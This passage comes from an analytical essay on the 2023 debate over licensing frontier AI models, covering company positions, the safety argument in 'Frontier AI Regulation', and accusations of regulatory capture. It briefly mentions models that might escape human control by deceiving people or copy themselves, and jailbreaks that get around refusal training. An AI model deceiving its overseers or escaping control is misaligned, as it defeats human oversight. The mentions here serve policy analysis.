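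Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified in July before the same subcommittee as Altman. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. Tests for misuse in biology, cyberattacks and radiological weapons would come first. He proposed that Congress make such tests mandatory "for all models", which, if he meant it literally, would cover far more models than Altman's threshold. The written testimony does not use the word "license".

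Amodei compared AI models to "cars or airplanes", which American law regulates differently. A carmaker certifies for itself that a new car meets federal safety standards, and the government can check afterward. An aircraft manufacturer needs the Federal Aviation Administration to certify a design before airlines can fly it. Amodei could therefore have been asking for compulsory standards, as for cars, or for what amounted to a license, as for airplanes.

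Amodei suggested NIST as the overseer, a measurement agency that, as the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* pointed out, cannot enforce rules unless Congress gives it new powers. That is a bigger problem for his plan than for Google's, in which NIST would only advise regulators that already have such powers. Amodei seems to have cared most about whether the tests would work. In the record published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, he warned that without good measurement a regulatory apparatus would "all be a rubber stamp". Three years later, Anthropic (2026) asked outright for a government agency with the authority to act on test results.

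Amodei wrote that strict standards might cause a substantial slowdown in AI development and that this "may be a necessary outcome". This was an unusual statement from a startup trying to raise billions of dollars to overtake OpenAI, although a slowdown would have affected its rivals too. In its June comment, Anthropic noted that nearly all the people skilled at red teaming worked in private AI laboratories. It therefore wanted good outside testers to exist before outside testing became compulsory. Without them, a newcomer might have had to wait for a competitor's staff to examine its product.

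The other two witnesses in July were the computer science professors Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Both specifically supported licensing, so they asked for more explicit government control than the company did.

### Developers of open-weight models, and Inflection

Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing open-weight models. *AI Policy @🤗*, the company's summary of its response to the NTIA, stressed documentation and transparency, so that people who did not build a model could understand and examine it. This approach suits a business that depends on other people publishing their work. It is also much less of a burden than a license, since a volunteer can write a description of a model but may not be able to get an agency's approval for it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, and Meta's chief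 AI scientist, Yann LeCun, both publicly attacked licensing.

In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, and let most businesses use it for free. Stability AI, a London startup, had published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, the year before. In May 2023 it wrote to the Senate to argue that open models improve both safety and competition. Meta could have afforded any plausible license fee, but a licensing agency might have forbidden it to publish a strong model at all.

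Inflection, a startup with a chatbot called Pi, favored licensing. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, argued in his book *The Coming Wave*, published in September 2023, that only licensed developers should build the most sophisticated AI systems. Inflection was a new entrant, about a year and a half old, but it had raised more than a billion dollars, some of it from Microsoft, and did not publish its models' weights.

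All the companies were willing to make voluntary promises. On July 21, seven of them, including Meta and Inflection, gave the White House safety commitments. According to Smith, these covered models more capable than GPT-4 and others already on the market, and included testing models before release and sharing information about risks. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

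### Did the positions follow the business models?

The four companies that are easiest to compare on both licensing and an agency divided as follows.

| Company | Licensing | New agency | Released open weights? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | For highly capable models and AI data centers | For | Small models only | Microsoft; Smith |
| Google | "Not opposed", but did not propose it | Preferred existing regulators, with NIST advising | Yes, but not its best models | Newsio; Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) |
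| Anthropic | Not by name; wanted compulsory tests before release | Suggested NIST | No | Anthropic; Amodei |
| IBM | Preferred rules for particular uses; conceded that some tools might need a license | Against, after wavering | Small models only | Montgomery |

Contrary to the simple prediction that incumbents would favor a licensing agency, Google and IBM both argued against one. Google was at least as much of an incumbent as OpenAI and could have paid for any compliance department the agency required. IBM had been in business for over a century.

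A defender of the moat theory could reply that licensing helps whichever company is ahead, and that Google was behind in chatbots that spring. This version of the theory is better, but it doesn't fit well with OpenAI's June proposal, whose moving threshold would probably have let Google catch up with GPT-4 without a license. It would be more convincing if the threshold were fixed, or if the agency were so slow that the first company to get a license kept its lead for years.

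The companies' business models explain their positions on licensing better than incumbency does. OpenAI, Microsoft and Inflection kept their strongest models closed and wanted licenses. Anthropic also kept its models closed and wanted something close to a license for dangerous ones. Meta and Hugging Face depended on open weights, and their best-known spokesmen attacked the idea of licensing. IBM, which sold mainly to other businesses, wanted rules for how AI was used.

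Google is again the exception. Like Microsoft, it sold access to closed models and rented out data centers, but only Microsoft called for either to be licensed. Google later became harder to classify, since by 2024 it could describe itself as one of a handful of companies that had released both state-of-the-art closed models and open-weight ones.

Where a company's position on licensing matched its business model, its beliefs about risk could explain both, as could self-interest. Someone who believes that a powerful model could help a terrorist has reason to keep its weights secret and to want licensing, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has reason to publish the weights and resent licensing. OpenAI and Anthropic had founders who had worried about catastrophic AI for years, so either explanation fits them.

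The developers agreed more closely on liability and antitrust, where their common interest is easier to see. Anthropic, much like OpenAI, objected to making developers solely responsible for harm and wanted businesses and users to share the responsibility. Google wanted the law to clarify the liability of everyone from researchers to end users. Google also asked for antitrust "competition safe harbors" so that companies could collaborate on safety research, and Anthropic asked regulators to explain what cooperation on safety the law allowed. There are decent arguments for each request, but a company would have reason to want less liability or more freedom to talk to its rivals even if it did not fear catastrophe.

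With so few companies, one can find support for almost any theory about their positions. A company's position might depend on whether its models are open or closed, whether it rents out computing power, whether it is ahead or behind, and whether its founders fear catastrophe. Those four traits give sixteen combinations, more than the number of companies. The companies were also not independent of each other. Hawley cited press reports that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI approached 49 percent, and Amodei told him that Google's stake in Anthropic was probably in the "low double digits". The count also depends on how one reads a single document. Of the four best-known sellers of closed models (OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic), two asked for licensing, or three if Anthropic's tests count as a license.

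## The case for licensing on safety grounds

Whether AI needed licensing is a separate question from why OpenAI asked for it, since a company can have a selfish reason to make a sound argument. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) gave the most detailed version of the safety argument. It proposed rules for "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Such a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, or escape human control by deceiving people.

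Their reasoning starts from the size of these harms. No company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and the lawsuits that Hawley favored would come too late. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate only models that could do too much damage to remedy adequately afterward. The case for inspecting these models in advance also depends on the claim that even a careful developer is unlikely to notice the danger or withdraw the model in time.

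### Why the check would have to come first

Developers often do not know what a new model will be able to do. A language model gets steadily better at predicting text as its developer adds computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared quite suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether these jumps are real, and some of the suddenness may come from how the skills are scored. For example, a test might give a model a point only if it gets all five digits of a sum right. If the model's accuracy on each digit rises gradually from 50 to 90 percent, its score jumps from 3 to 59 percent. Regulators would still have reason to worry about such jumps, since a person making a weapon also has to get every step right.

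New abilities also appear after release. Users discovered that a language model solves more problems if they ask it to reason step by step, and customers can add skills by fine-tuning a model or connecting it to a search engine. Anderljung and colleagues quote Anthropic's Amodei, who said that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. This is a problem for licensing, because a test before release would miss abilities that only wide use reveals. They propose continuing to check models after release, perhaps with a light reassessment every three months, and ensuring that the developer can withdraw a model at short notice.

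Safeguards are unreliable too. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings, called jailbreaks, that get around the training. The same request can also be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it. For example, a request for persuasive text may come from a company that wants it for its staff or from a propagandist who wants it for a disinformation campaign.

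Finally, models spread beyond their original developers. Running a model costs far less than training it, so many more people can misuse one than could build it. They can get it if the developer publishes it, somebody steals it, or another developer reproduces it. LLaMA leaked within about a week of its announcement. An outside group published a rough equal of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, two years after DeepMind announced it. DeepMind had a language model better than OpenAI's GPT-3 within seven months of GPT-3's announcement. A leak is more worrying than one rich laboratory catching up with another, which is ordinary competition, because a leak makes the model available to everybody and nobody can take it back.

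If a model might have dangerous abilities that its developer has missed, and nobody can recall it after release, the last chance to stop it is before release. Someone can also steal a model before its release, so some checks must happen before or during training. Anderljung and colleagues therefore considered licenses for both training and release.

The safety argument for licensing depended on a forecast. "Frontier AI Regulation," a paper published in July 2023, said that the models then in use did not appear to have sufficiently dangerous abilities, but that it would be prudent to assume the next generation could. Its most concrete example of a danger was a drug-discovery program that researchers had asked to look for poisons. The program identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. The proposed license would not have applied to it, because the paper's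 definition of a frontier model covers only general-purpose models. The paper said that other laws should deal with specialized programs.

### What the white paper proposed

Licensing was only one part of the plan Anderljung and colleagues proposed. They wanted AI experts, academics and consumer representatives to help write safety standards, which could later become law. They also wanted compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers, so that regulators could see what developers were doing. The mildest way to enforce the standards was voluntary certification, which they thought would not be enough. A stronger option was an authority that could fine companies, but it would act only after a violation, whereas a license was meant to prevent one.

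"Frontier AI Regulation," a 2023 paper, supported licensing only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It cautioned that licensing might be excessive for the systems of that time. A license to deploy a model would resemble the approval of a medicine. Licenses for development are rarer, but the paper cited precedents. In the United States, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a certificate to test it, and most laboratories that keep certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and submit to inspections. Under a development license, an AI company might have to protect its models from theft and assess the risks before starting a new training run.

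The test results would then determine what a developer could do with the model:

| Assessed risk | Example | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| None found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific papers as well as a person but has no new insights | Limits on who gets the weights, and close monitoring for perhaps a year |
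| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict pathogens that escape them | Identity checks on users, banned uses, limits on fine-tuning |
| Severe risks that nobody can reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No deployment, and possibly deletion |

Anderljung and colleagues were clearer than OpenAI about open weights. They called open models an important public good, but thought it might be prudent to keep potentially dangerous frontier models closed until safe deployment was "demonstrably feasible". They also discussed a moving threshold like OpenAI's and noted a flaw. A new model that used less computing power than one already shown to be safe might look weaker, yet be more dangerous because of a better algorithm or better data.

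The white paper's resemblance to OpenAI's proposals reflects who wrote it. Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI, the research arm of a startup. A ninth did the work while a contractor for OpenAI. The others came mostly from universities and think tanks. The white paper cautions that its authors did not necessarily endorse all of it, nor their employers any of it. But its examples of licensed industries are the same four, in the same order, as in OpenAI's June comment to the NTIA. The white paper is therefore not independent support for OpenAI's plan.

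The paper itself raised several of the critics' worries. It said that a licensing regime could centralize power in the companies that held licenses, and that regulation can strengthen incumbents, an effect lawmakers should actively combat. Officials who knew less than the companies might end up serving the companies' interests. A government might abuse its power over who could build AI, or keep adding to the list of dangerous abilities until the rules burdened harmless models. The paper suggested subsidies for small developers, powers to stop abuses of market dominance, and a waiting period before former regulators could work for companies they had overseen. It explained the problems better than the remedies, most of which got only a sentence or so.

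### Supporters with no stake in a leading developer

Marcus, the psychologist who testified beside Altman, wanted an agency that could review a system before release and recall it if it was flawed, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*. In his written answers, Marcus added that the companies should pay for the inspections. He had founded AI companies himself, as he mentioned in *In the Rush to AI, We Can’t Afford to Trust Big Tech*, but he asked for more than Altman did.

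Bengio and Russell, the professors who testified in July, also supported licensing. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told the senators that AI had improved "often in surprising ways". He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Meta's LeCun, and he said all three had revised their estimates of when AI would match people's broad abilities. LeCun nevertheless attacked licensing.

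In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) described his research as being about how people can keep power over machines that become more powerful than they are. According to The Millennium Project's *The need for AGI regulation*, he wanted developers to prove that a system was safe before the public could use it, and a regulator to remove violators from the market. Anderljung and colleagues called reliable control of powerful models a largely unsolved problem, so Russell's rule might have stopped every developer, including OpenAI.

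Anderljung and colleagues also quote Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, who said, "I think we need a licensing regime". His reasons included keeping powerful models from America's competitors, which is more a national security concern than one about accidents. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the open letter calling for a six-month pause, joined the youth group Encode Justice in declaring "firm support" for a tiered federal licensing system like the one Blumenthal and Hawley proposed. They hoped it would address existing harms as well as catastrophes. In a January 2022 poll, before ChatGPT's release, 52 percent supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance.

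This support rules out one version of the accusation, that the companies invented the safety argument as a cover story. People with nothing obvious to gain from a license found the argument convincing, and some wanted stricter rules than Altman did. Their support does not show that the argument is correct, because other experts with no stake in a leading developer rejected it. It also does not settle the companies' motives, since the bootleggers in Yandle's account profited from rules that the Baptists sincerely supported.

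### The objection that licensing cannot work

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued that malicious people would ignore a licensing requirement. To catch them, a government could require data centers to report customers who used a great deal of computing power. That might work while training takes a lot of hardware, but training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition program to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million would cost less than $3 million seven years later, and the government would have to watch far more people.

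They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, could be trained for less than $1 million. Its training had used 384 graphics processors for 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours. At the rental prices they give, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a price near the low end, which a bulk buyer could probably get. But OpenAI did not want licensing to cover models like Falcon.

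Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that licensing might gain "a few years of time". Supporters see that delay as the purpose of licensing. Security researchers often keep a new flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted to treat dangerous models similarly. For example, companies that make DNA to order could start screening for dangerous sequences before a model that can design them becomes cheap.

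How long a license could delay the spread of a dangerous ability depends on how fast costs fall, and later estimates support the critics. Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, predicted in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that any given ability would become about ten times cheaper within a year. If that rate lasted, an ability that cost $100 million would cost $1 million after two years. A license could still delay the spread, but a government would need more and more surveillance to prevent it permanently, as Kapoor and Narayanan warned.

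They also argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies making the best models, which would worsen other risks. If thousands of applications depend on one model, a security flaw in that model exposes them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, it may reject the same person everywhere. A few developers would also have great influence over what people may say to a chatbot and what opinions they hear from it.

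The two arguments can both hold if honest companies obey the law and criminals do not, though there is some tension between them, since a license that nobody can enforce should not keep anyone out. Those who favor licensing on safety grounds reply that a variety of models protects society against a shared flaw but not against a model that can help build a weapon. One careless release would be enough to make such a model available, and twenty developers have more chances to make that mistake than three do. The weight of the objection therefore depends on whether the greater danger is a flaw in a widely used model or the release of a single catastrophic one.

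### The objection that licensing concentrates power

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, objected mainly to the concentration of power. The essay began as a critical review of the white paper, which its writers had sent him before publication. One of them helped him strengthen his criticism.

He argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that people will use it only for good. To prevent misuse, a developer has to keep the model to itself and offer the public a restricted service. But the full model is far more powerful than the service, and people inside the company can alter it, study it and use it to build better models, so their lead grows. Anyone who wants to compete must train a model, steal one, or get a job at a company that has one. If AI becomes the most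 powerful technology in history, he says, the groups with full access could become more powerful than any state. The licensing board would also be extraordinarily powerful, since it would decide who could join them.

Howard thought that if AI stops improving before it becomes that powerful, licensing would be unnecessary and might give some companies a protected market, which society could tolerate. If AI keeps improving, he argued, licensing would create the dangerous imbalance. Supporters wanted licensing for this second case, which is where he opposed it most strongly. He proposed instead to regulate risky uses of AI, make companies disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and protect dangerous equipment such as machines that print DNA. He thought open models would let many more experts find and counter threats.

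The claim that developing a model cannot do harm rests on the idea that a model does nothing until somebody uses it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that the line between development and use is blurry. Well before releasing a model to the public, a company tests it on hired workers and uses it internally, and someone may steal it during that time. Ball adds that rules on use can overwhelm the police. If criminals used AI to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, officers would have to respond to each one, while the developer might have no duty to make further frauds harder.

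A deeper disagreement is whether defenders would keep up with attackers if everybody had the best models. Howard thought they would, because most people are not malicious. That is plausible for software, where defenders can also use a good model to find and fix flaws. It is less plausible for pathogens, because a single attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes time to make and distribute. The white paper listed this balance between attack and defense as an unknown.

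Howard is persuasive about the dangers of unequal access, but a license would not have created the inequality. OpenAI was already withholding the weights of its best models, though no law required it to. A license could, however, stop others from narrowing the gap by publishing comparable models. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard argued that large companies rarely release their best models and usually sell access to them, so a law that restricts only release does not affect those companies. Altman's license would also have covered development, which answers this complaint but not Howard's concern about who would hold the power.

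He was less convincing when he wrote that only bombing data centers and watching every computer in the world could enforce such rules. That might be true of a worldwide ban without exceptions, but a law covering a few large companies could achieve something with much less enforcement. He also expected volunteers to train large models together on their gaming computers. Two years later, Ball reported that scattered networks of computers could train only "modestly sophisticated" models.

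### Disclosure instead of permission

Kapoor and Narayanan also joined three Stanford researchers in answering the NTIA's request for comments. Their submission, which Stanford HAI (2023) published, cites Kapoor and Narayanan's own essay against restrictions on who can build models, so it is not a separate criticism of licensing. As an alternative, the group proposes that the government track which products depend on which models, much as the highway safety agency can trace a faulty batch of brakes and recall the cars. Developers of closed models would have to give outside researchers access. Anyone who published an open model would first have to evaluate it publicly, and the companies that built products on it would be responsible for those products. The government would also help protect likely targets of misuse, such as social media platforms and vulnerable software.

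A compulsory evaluation before release is still ex ante regulation, but it differs from a license in what happens after a bad result. Suppose the evaluation shows that an open model gives very good advice on making nerve gas. Under a licensing system, the agency could refuse to let the developer publish the weights. Under a pure disclosure rule, the developer could publish them anyway, and attackers could learn from the published evaluation which model to download. Disclosure is much better suited to more ordinary faults, such as a tendency to leak credit card numbers, which outsiders can find and a developer can fix. Licensing also requires disclosure, because the agency needs information about a model to judge it.

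Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that phrases like "dangerous capabilities" have no self-evident meaning, and that a new super-regulator might conflict with existing agencies. It favors reports of harmful incidents, and outside audits under government oversight. Ho (2024) examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and cautions against rushing into heavy regulation because a proposal may be technically impossible, illegal or counterproductive. That caution also applies to the Stanford and Princeton plan.

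*An FDA for AI?*, by Carpenter and Ezell, lists several problems with the comparison to medicines, including the difficulty of defining the product and deep uncertainty about the harms. Unlike a pill, an AI model may change nearly every week. Drug trials can count side effects among thousands of patients, but no trial can measure how often a model causes a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell object to copying the drug system simplistically, but they do not rule out every form of prior approval. American law would also allow some form of it. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the Constitution's protection of free speech might extend to a model's algorithms or outputs but would not rule out regulation.

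Some critics thought licensing went too far, but Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls it insufficient on its own, especially if it covers only the most capable models.

### Licensing the regulators

Ball accepted much of the safety case in 2025 but still rejected a licensing agency. He agreed that the most advanced models were the most likely source of dangers society had not prepared for, and that free societies may guard against catastrophic misuse. But he doubted that one government agency could do this well. He thought it would probably lack money and adopt new technology slowly. The developers might capture it, and so might lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose jobs AI threatened, because a single agency with power over all advanced AI would give them one place to lobby for restrictions. He did not rely on the accusation against OpenAI,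 and thought technology companies had seldom lobbied in recent decades for regulation that would keep out competitors.

He did not want to leave the problem to the courts either. Victims of telephone swindles cannot sue the phone company, and he thought AI developers deserved similar protection when customers misused their models. Lawsuits are also wasteful, since by most estimates only about half the money awarded reaches the victims. A developer of open-weight models might lose nearly every case, because it could always have made the model safer by keeping it closed.

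His alternative moves the license from the developer to the regulator:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that write safety standards and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which certifies that it meets the standards and audits it every year.
3. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models cannot sue the developer for it, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
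4. If a private body is negligent, the commission can revoke its license, and every developer that it certified loses the protection.

The last rule is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body. Competition between the bodies should keep costs down, and one of them could specialize in open-weight models. This system would be much less likely to exclude a newcomer than the agency Altman proposed, because no developer would need permission to train or release a model.

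Joining is voluntary, which also makes the proposal a weaker answer to the original argument, because a developer could decline and publish a dangerous model without any check. Protection from lawsuits is a good reason to join if the likely harms are frauds or ordinary cyberattacks, but a weaker one if the harm is a pandemic, since no developer could pay the damages anyway. Ball allowed that the protection might not apply in full to the largest disasters, such as those causing more than $500 million in damage. The public would then not have to give up its claims after such a disaster, but developers would have less reason to join.

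## The accusation that licensing was meant to block competitors

Ball rejected a licensing agency but did not accuse OpenAI of trying to shut out its rivals. Many others did, starting within days of Altman's testimony.

The accusation is harder to answer if it does not require anyone to have lied. In May 2023 OpenAI had the most famous product in its field, and a Google engineer had just argued in a leaked memo that such a lead would not last. OpenAI's leaders may well have feared dangerous AI. But Congress had options besides licensing, such as lawsuits, disclosure or rules for particular uses, and a company recommending one option has a reason to pick whichever hurts its rivals most. Licensing can stop a newcomer before it has sold anything, and it would be especially difficult for open-weight developers.

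Licensing could have helped OpenAI even though OpenAI would have needed a license too. Companies often support regulation because it raises their rivals' costs, as the economics newsletter Knowledge Problem pointed out in a discussion of Altman's testimony, citing a 1983 model by the economists Salop and Scheffman. Suppose a small company can serve a customer for $10 a month, and competition keeps everyone's price near that. A new rule adds $3 to the small company's cost and $1 to the leader's. If the price rises to $13, the leader earns $2 more per customer.

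Most versions of the accusation claim both that licensing would have reduced competition, whatever its advocates wanted, and that they asked for it for that reason. Critics can support the first claim with an economic model or the history of another industry. The second requires evidence of what particular people wanted, such as an internal memo or a habit of supporting only rules that hurt others.

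### How a license could hurt a rival

Fixed compliance costs, such as lawyers and safety tests, weigh most heavily on small companies. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, told the Washington Examiner that startups "may not have time or cash" for the legal process. He did not accuse Altman of wanting this effect. Nobody could reliably estimate the cost, because OpenAI had not said what the process would involve. A legislature can reduce the disadvantage to small companies, for instance by giving them lighter duties.

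Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of the copies, and anyone can retrain one to ignore its safety training. A license that required lasting control would therefore exclude developers of open-weight models, whether they were volunteers or a company as rich as Meta. Every seller of closed models would benefit, including those far behind OpenAI, because a good free model limits what they can charge. But the lack of control is also the main safety argument against publishing a dangerous model, so a company's support for such a condition is weak evidence of its motive.

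Incumbents could also shape the tests. Officials who know they do not understand a technology ask the people who do, and *Law Proofing the Future* points out that in AI these are mostly the dominant companies, which have their own interests. Such a company can gain an advantage just by recommending what it already does. In the interview study *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer said that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, because they then avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. If the official test counted how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests with its maker's filters switched on, for example, OpenAI would have had years of practice, while an open-weight model, which anyone can run without filters, would start at a disadvantage. In *Licensing is neither feasible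 nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that licensed companies could also gain an advantage in public debate, by dismissing critics as uninformed outsiders without engaging with their arguments.

Finally, an agency can take a long time to decide whether a model is safe enough. The leader can sell its approved model while it waits for permission to release the next one, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell. If training budgets at the frontier grow 2.4-fold a year, as Cottier and colleagues found, a model held up for a year will have to compete with models that cost more than twice as much to train. Officials don't have to be corrupt to cause such delays, since they will get more blame for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a harmless one. But the delays give companies a strong reason to court the agency. An expert at an American think tank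 told Wei and colleagues that the interpretation of a single line of law could determine whether a company survives, and expected companies to hire many former officials as a result.

The vagueness of Altman's plan made this worry more reasonable, because the agency would have to decide whatever Congress left undefined. The law professor Margot Kaminski said she was "a little perplexed by what he's proposing", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. An article in The Conversation warned that the industry might influence a new agency. It suggested that the government license auditors instead of AI companies, which would have given an agency less opportunity to delay a particular developer.

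### The accusers of May 2023

Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, objected in a tweet that Techdirt quoted that compulsory licensing of training would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few". His claim was only about the effect of licensing. It was also in his own interest, since his company's website depends on people publishing models.

In AIwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023), Alex Ratner, the chief executive of the startup Snorkel AI, agreed that people should take AI's risks seriously but called the proposal self-serving and "designed to reserve AI for a chosen few like OpenAI". This was a claim about intent, but his reasons supported only a claim about effect. Few companies could already afford to train large models, and he thought early regulation would make their lead permanent. Ratner had a startup to protect, but so did Florian Douetteau,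 the chief executive of the software company Dataiku, who applauded licensing in the same article and worried only about whether the process could keep pace with the technology.

Free-market groups joined in the accusation the same week. Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation, urged Congress not to create "Sam Altman's regulatory moat", mainly citing compliance costs and competition with China. A column in Townhall (2023), a conservative news site, argued that Altman's fears about jobs and misinformation did not justify a rush to regulate, and that a wish for barriers to competition was the "more likely reason" for OpenAI's position. Many later accusers also inferred a hidden motive from a bad argument. This inference is weak because people often sincerely believe bad arguments. The column also chose fears that were easier to dismiss, since the safety tests Altman described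 to Kennedy were for dangers such as a model copying itself and escaping, which have little to do with jobs or misinformation.

Techdirt made the fullest case that month. It relied on the Google memo and on a pattern of large companies becoming receptive to regulation when they fear upstarts. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had told senators in 2018 that he was open to more oversight, and cryptocurrency companies had asked for rules. The Dispatch's *The Worst Possible Reason to Support New AI Regulation* also cited a long history of incumbents demanding regulation.

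The pattern is real, but critics of regulation disagreed about how well it fits technology companies. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball wrote that large technology companies had often turned existing regulations to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers to competition. Zuckerberg also seems to fit the pattern poorly. He spoke after the news that a political consultancy had obtained the data of nearly 90 million Facebook users, when he badly needed to calm the senators in front of him, so he seems more likely to have been trying to win back trust than to exclude a competitor. Techdirt's own writer was unsure that Altman fully recognized the implications of what he was asking for, which fits poorly with the conclusion that he wanted Congress to shield him from competitors.

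Altman publicly answered the accusation. According to the Mammoth Times, he wrote, "Regulatory capture is bad, and we shouldn't mess with models below the threshold," and called open-source models and small startups "obviously important". He had told the senators much the same, but added that small developers would still have to "comply with things". Exempting models below the threshold is a good answer to the complaint that licensing would crush a five-person startup, but it does not help a developer that wants to publish a model above the threshold. His statements are also weak evidence of motive, because a company that wanted to exclude its rivals would be unlikely to admit it.

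Hedger, a commentator quoted in the same article, thought the motive did not matter much. Even if Altman's motives were "purely noble", Hedger said, other companies that could afford to comply would take advantage of the system. Hedger's example was IBM, though IBM's witness had argued against a new agency. The general point is sound, and it is also why proof of harm to competition would not show that Altman intended it.

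### The investors

Marc Andreessen, who runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in technology startups, made the accusation famous. In June, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) applied Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers to AI, using Prohibition as the original example. He wrote that the Baptists of AI truly believe in the danger, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open source. He thought the bootleggers usually win because the Baptists are naive. Fortune (2023) reported in July that he had repeated the comparison on one of his firm's podcasts.

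Andreessen's evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers had wanted to end the problem of banks that were too big to fail, but the same banks later grew much larger, and Andreessen concluded that they had taken over the reform. However, the banks might have grown even faster without the law, and we can't infer from their growth who wrote it, or anything about Altman.

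Andreessen's version of the theory is also hard to disprove. He added that anyone who receives a salary or a grant for warning about AI is probably a bootlegger too, which would rule out most independent sources. By that standard, his own opinion should be disregarded, since his firm profits when startups can challenge the leaders. Andreessen Horowitz also said in 2023 that it would give money to politicians who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any general regulation of AI.

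Andreessen made two better points. He wrote that impugning people's motives is not enough and that one should also consider their arguments. He also advised readers to judge people who build AI by their actions rather than their words when they warn against it, which at least suggests a way to test their motives.

*Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) described a talk in Los Angeles that September at which Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, had the audience shout, "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" His grievance came from Benchmark's investment in Tropos Networks, whose equipment could provide free wireless internet across a city's downtown. Gurley said hundreds of mayors were excited about it. Then Verizon and Comcast used lobbyists to push bills through the Pennsylvania legislature that protected them from such challengers,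 and similar laws spread to other states.

Gurley said that AI incumbents were spreading a negative message about open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". The Tropos story shows that incumbents sometimes do what he accused OpenAI of doing. The evidence of intent in that case was good, because Verizon and Comcast had sent lobbyists to support particular bills. For AI, Mollman reports only that Gurley showed the audience a newspaper article about Altman's testimony and said that Altman was just getting started.

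The more damaging evidence in Mollman's article comes from OpenAI itself. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained to The Verge why the company no longer published its models. He said it had been "flat out" wrong to publish them, because AI would one day be so powerful that doing so would be unwise. But he added that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He thus admitted that OpenAI kept secrets for commercial reasons as well as for safety. This does not prove that the company wanted to impose the same secrecy on others, but it makes it difficult to believe that OpenAI considered only safety when it decided what to say about open models two months later.

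### LeCun, Ng and the people they accused

By October the dispute had divided some of the best-known researchers in the field. Shortly before Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, Meta's LeCun told the Financial Times that the advocates of regulation "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", according to a copy of the interview on Today in the Markets. On October 29, in posts on X that DailyAI reproduced, he accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Hassabis of "massive corporate lobbying" and of trying to capture the regulation of the industry. He wrote that if they succeeded, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control AI, and through it people's "entire digital diet".

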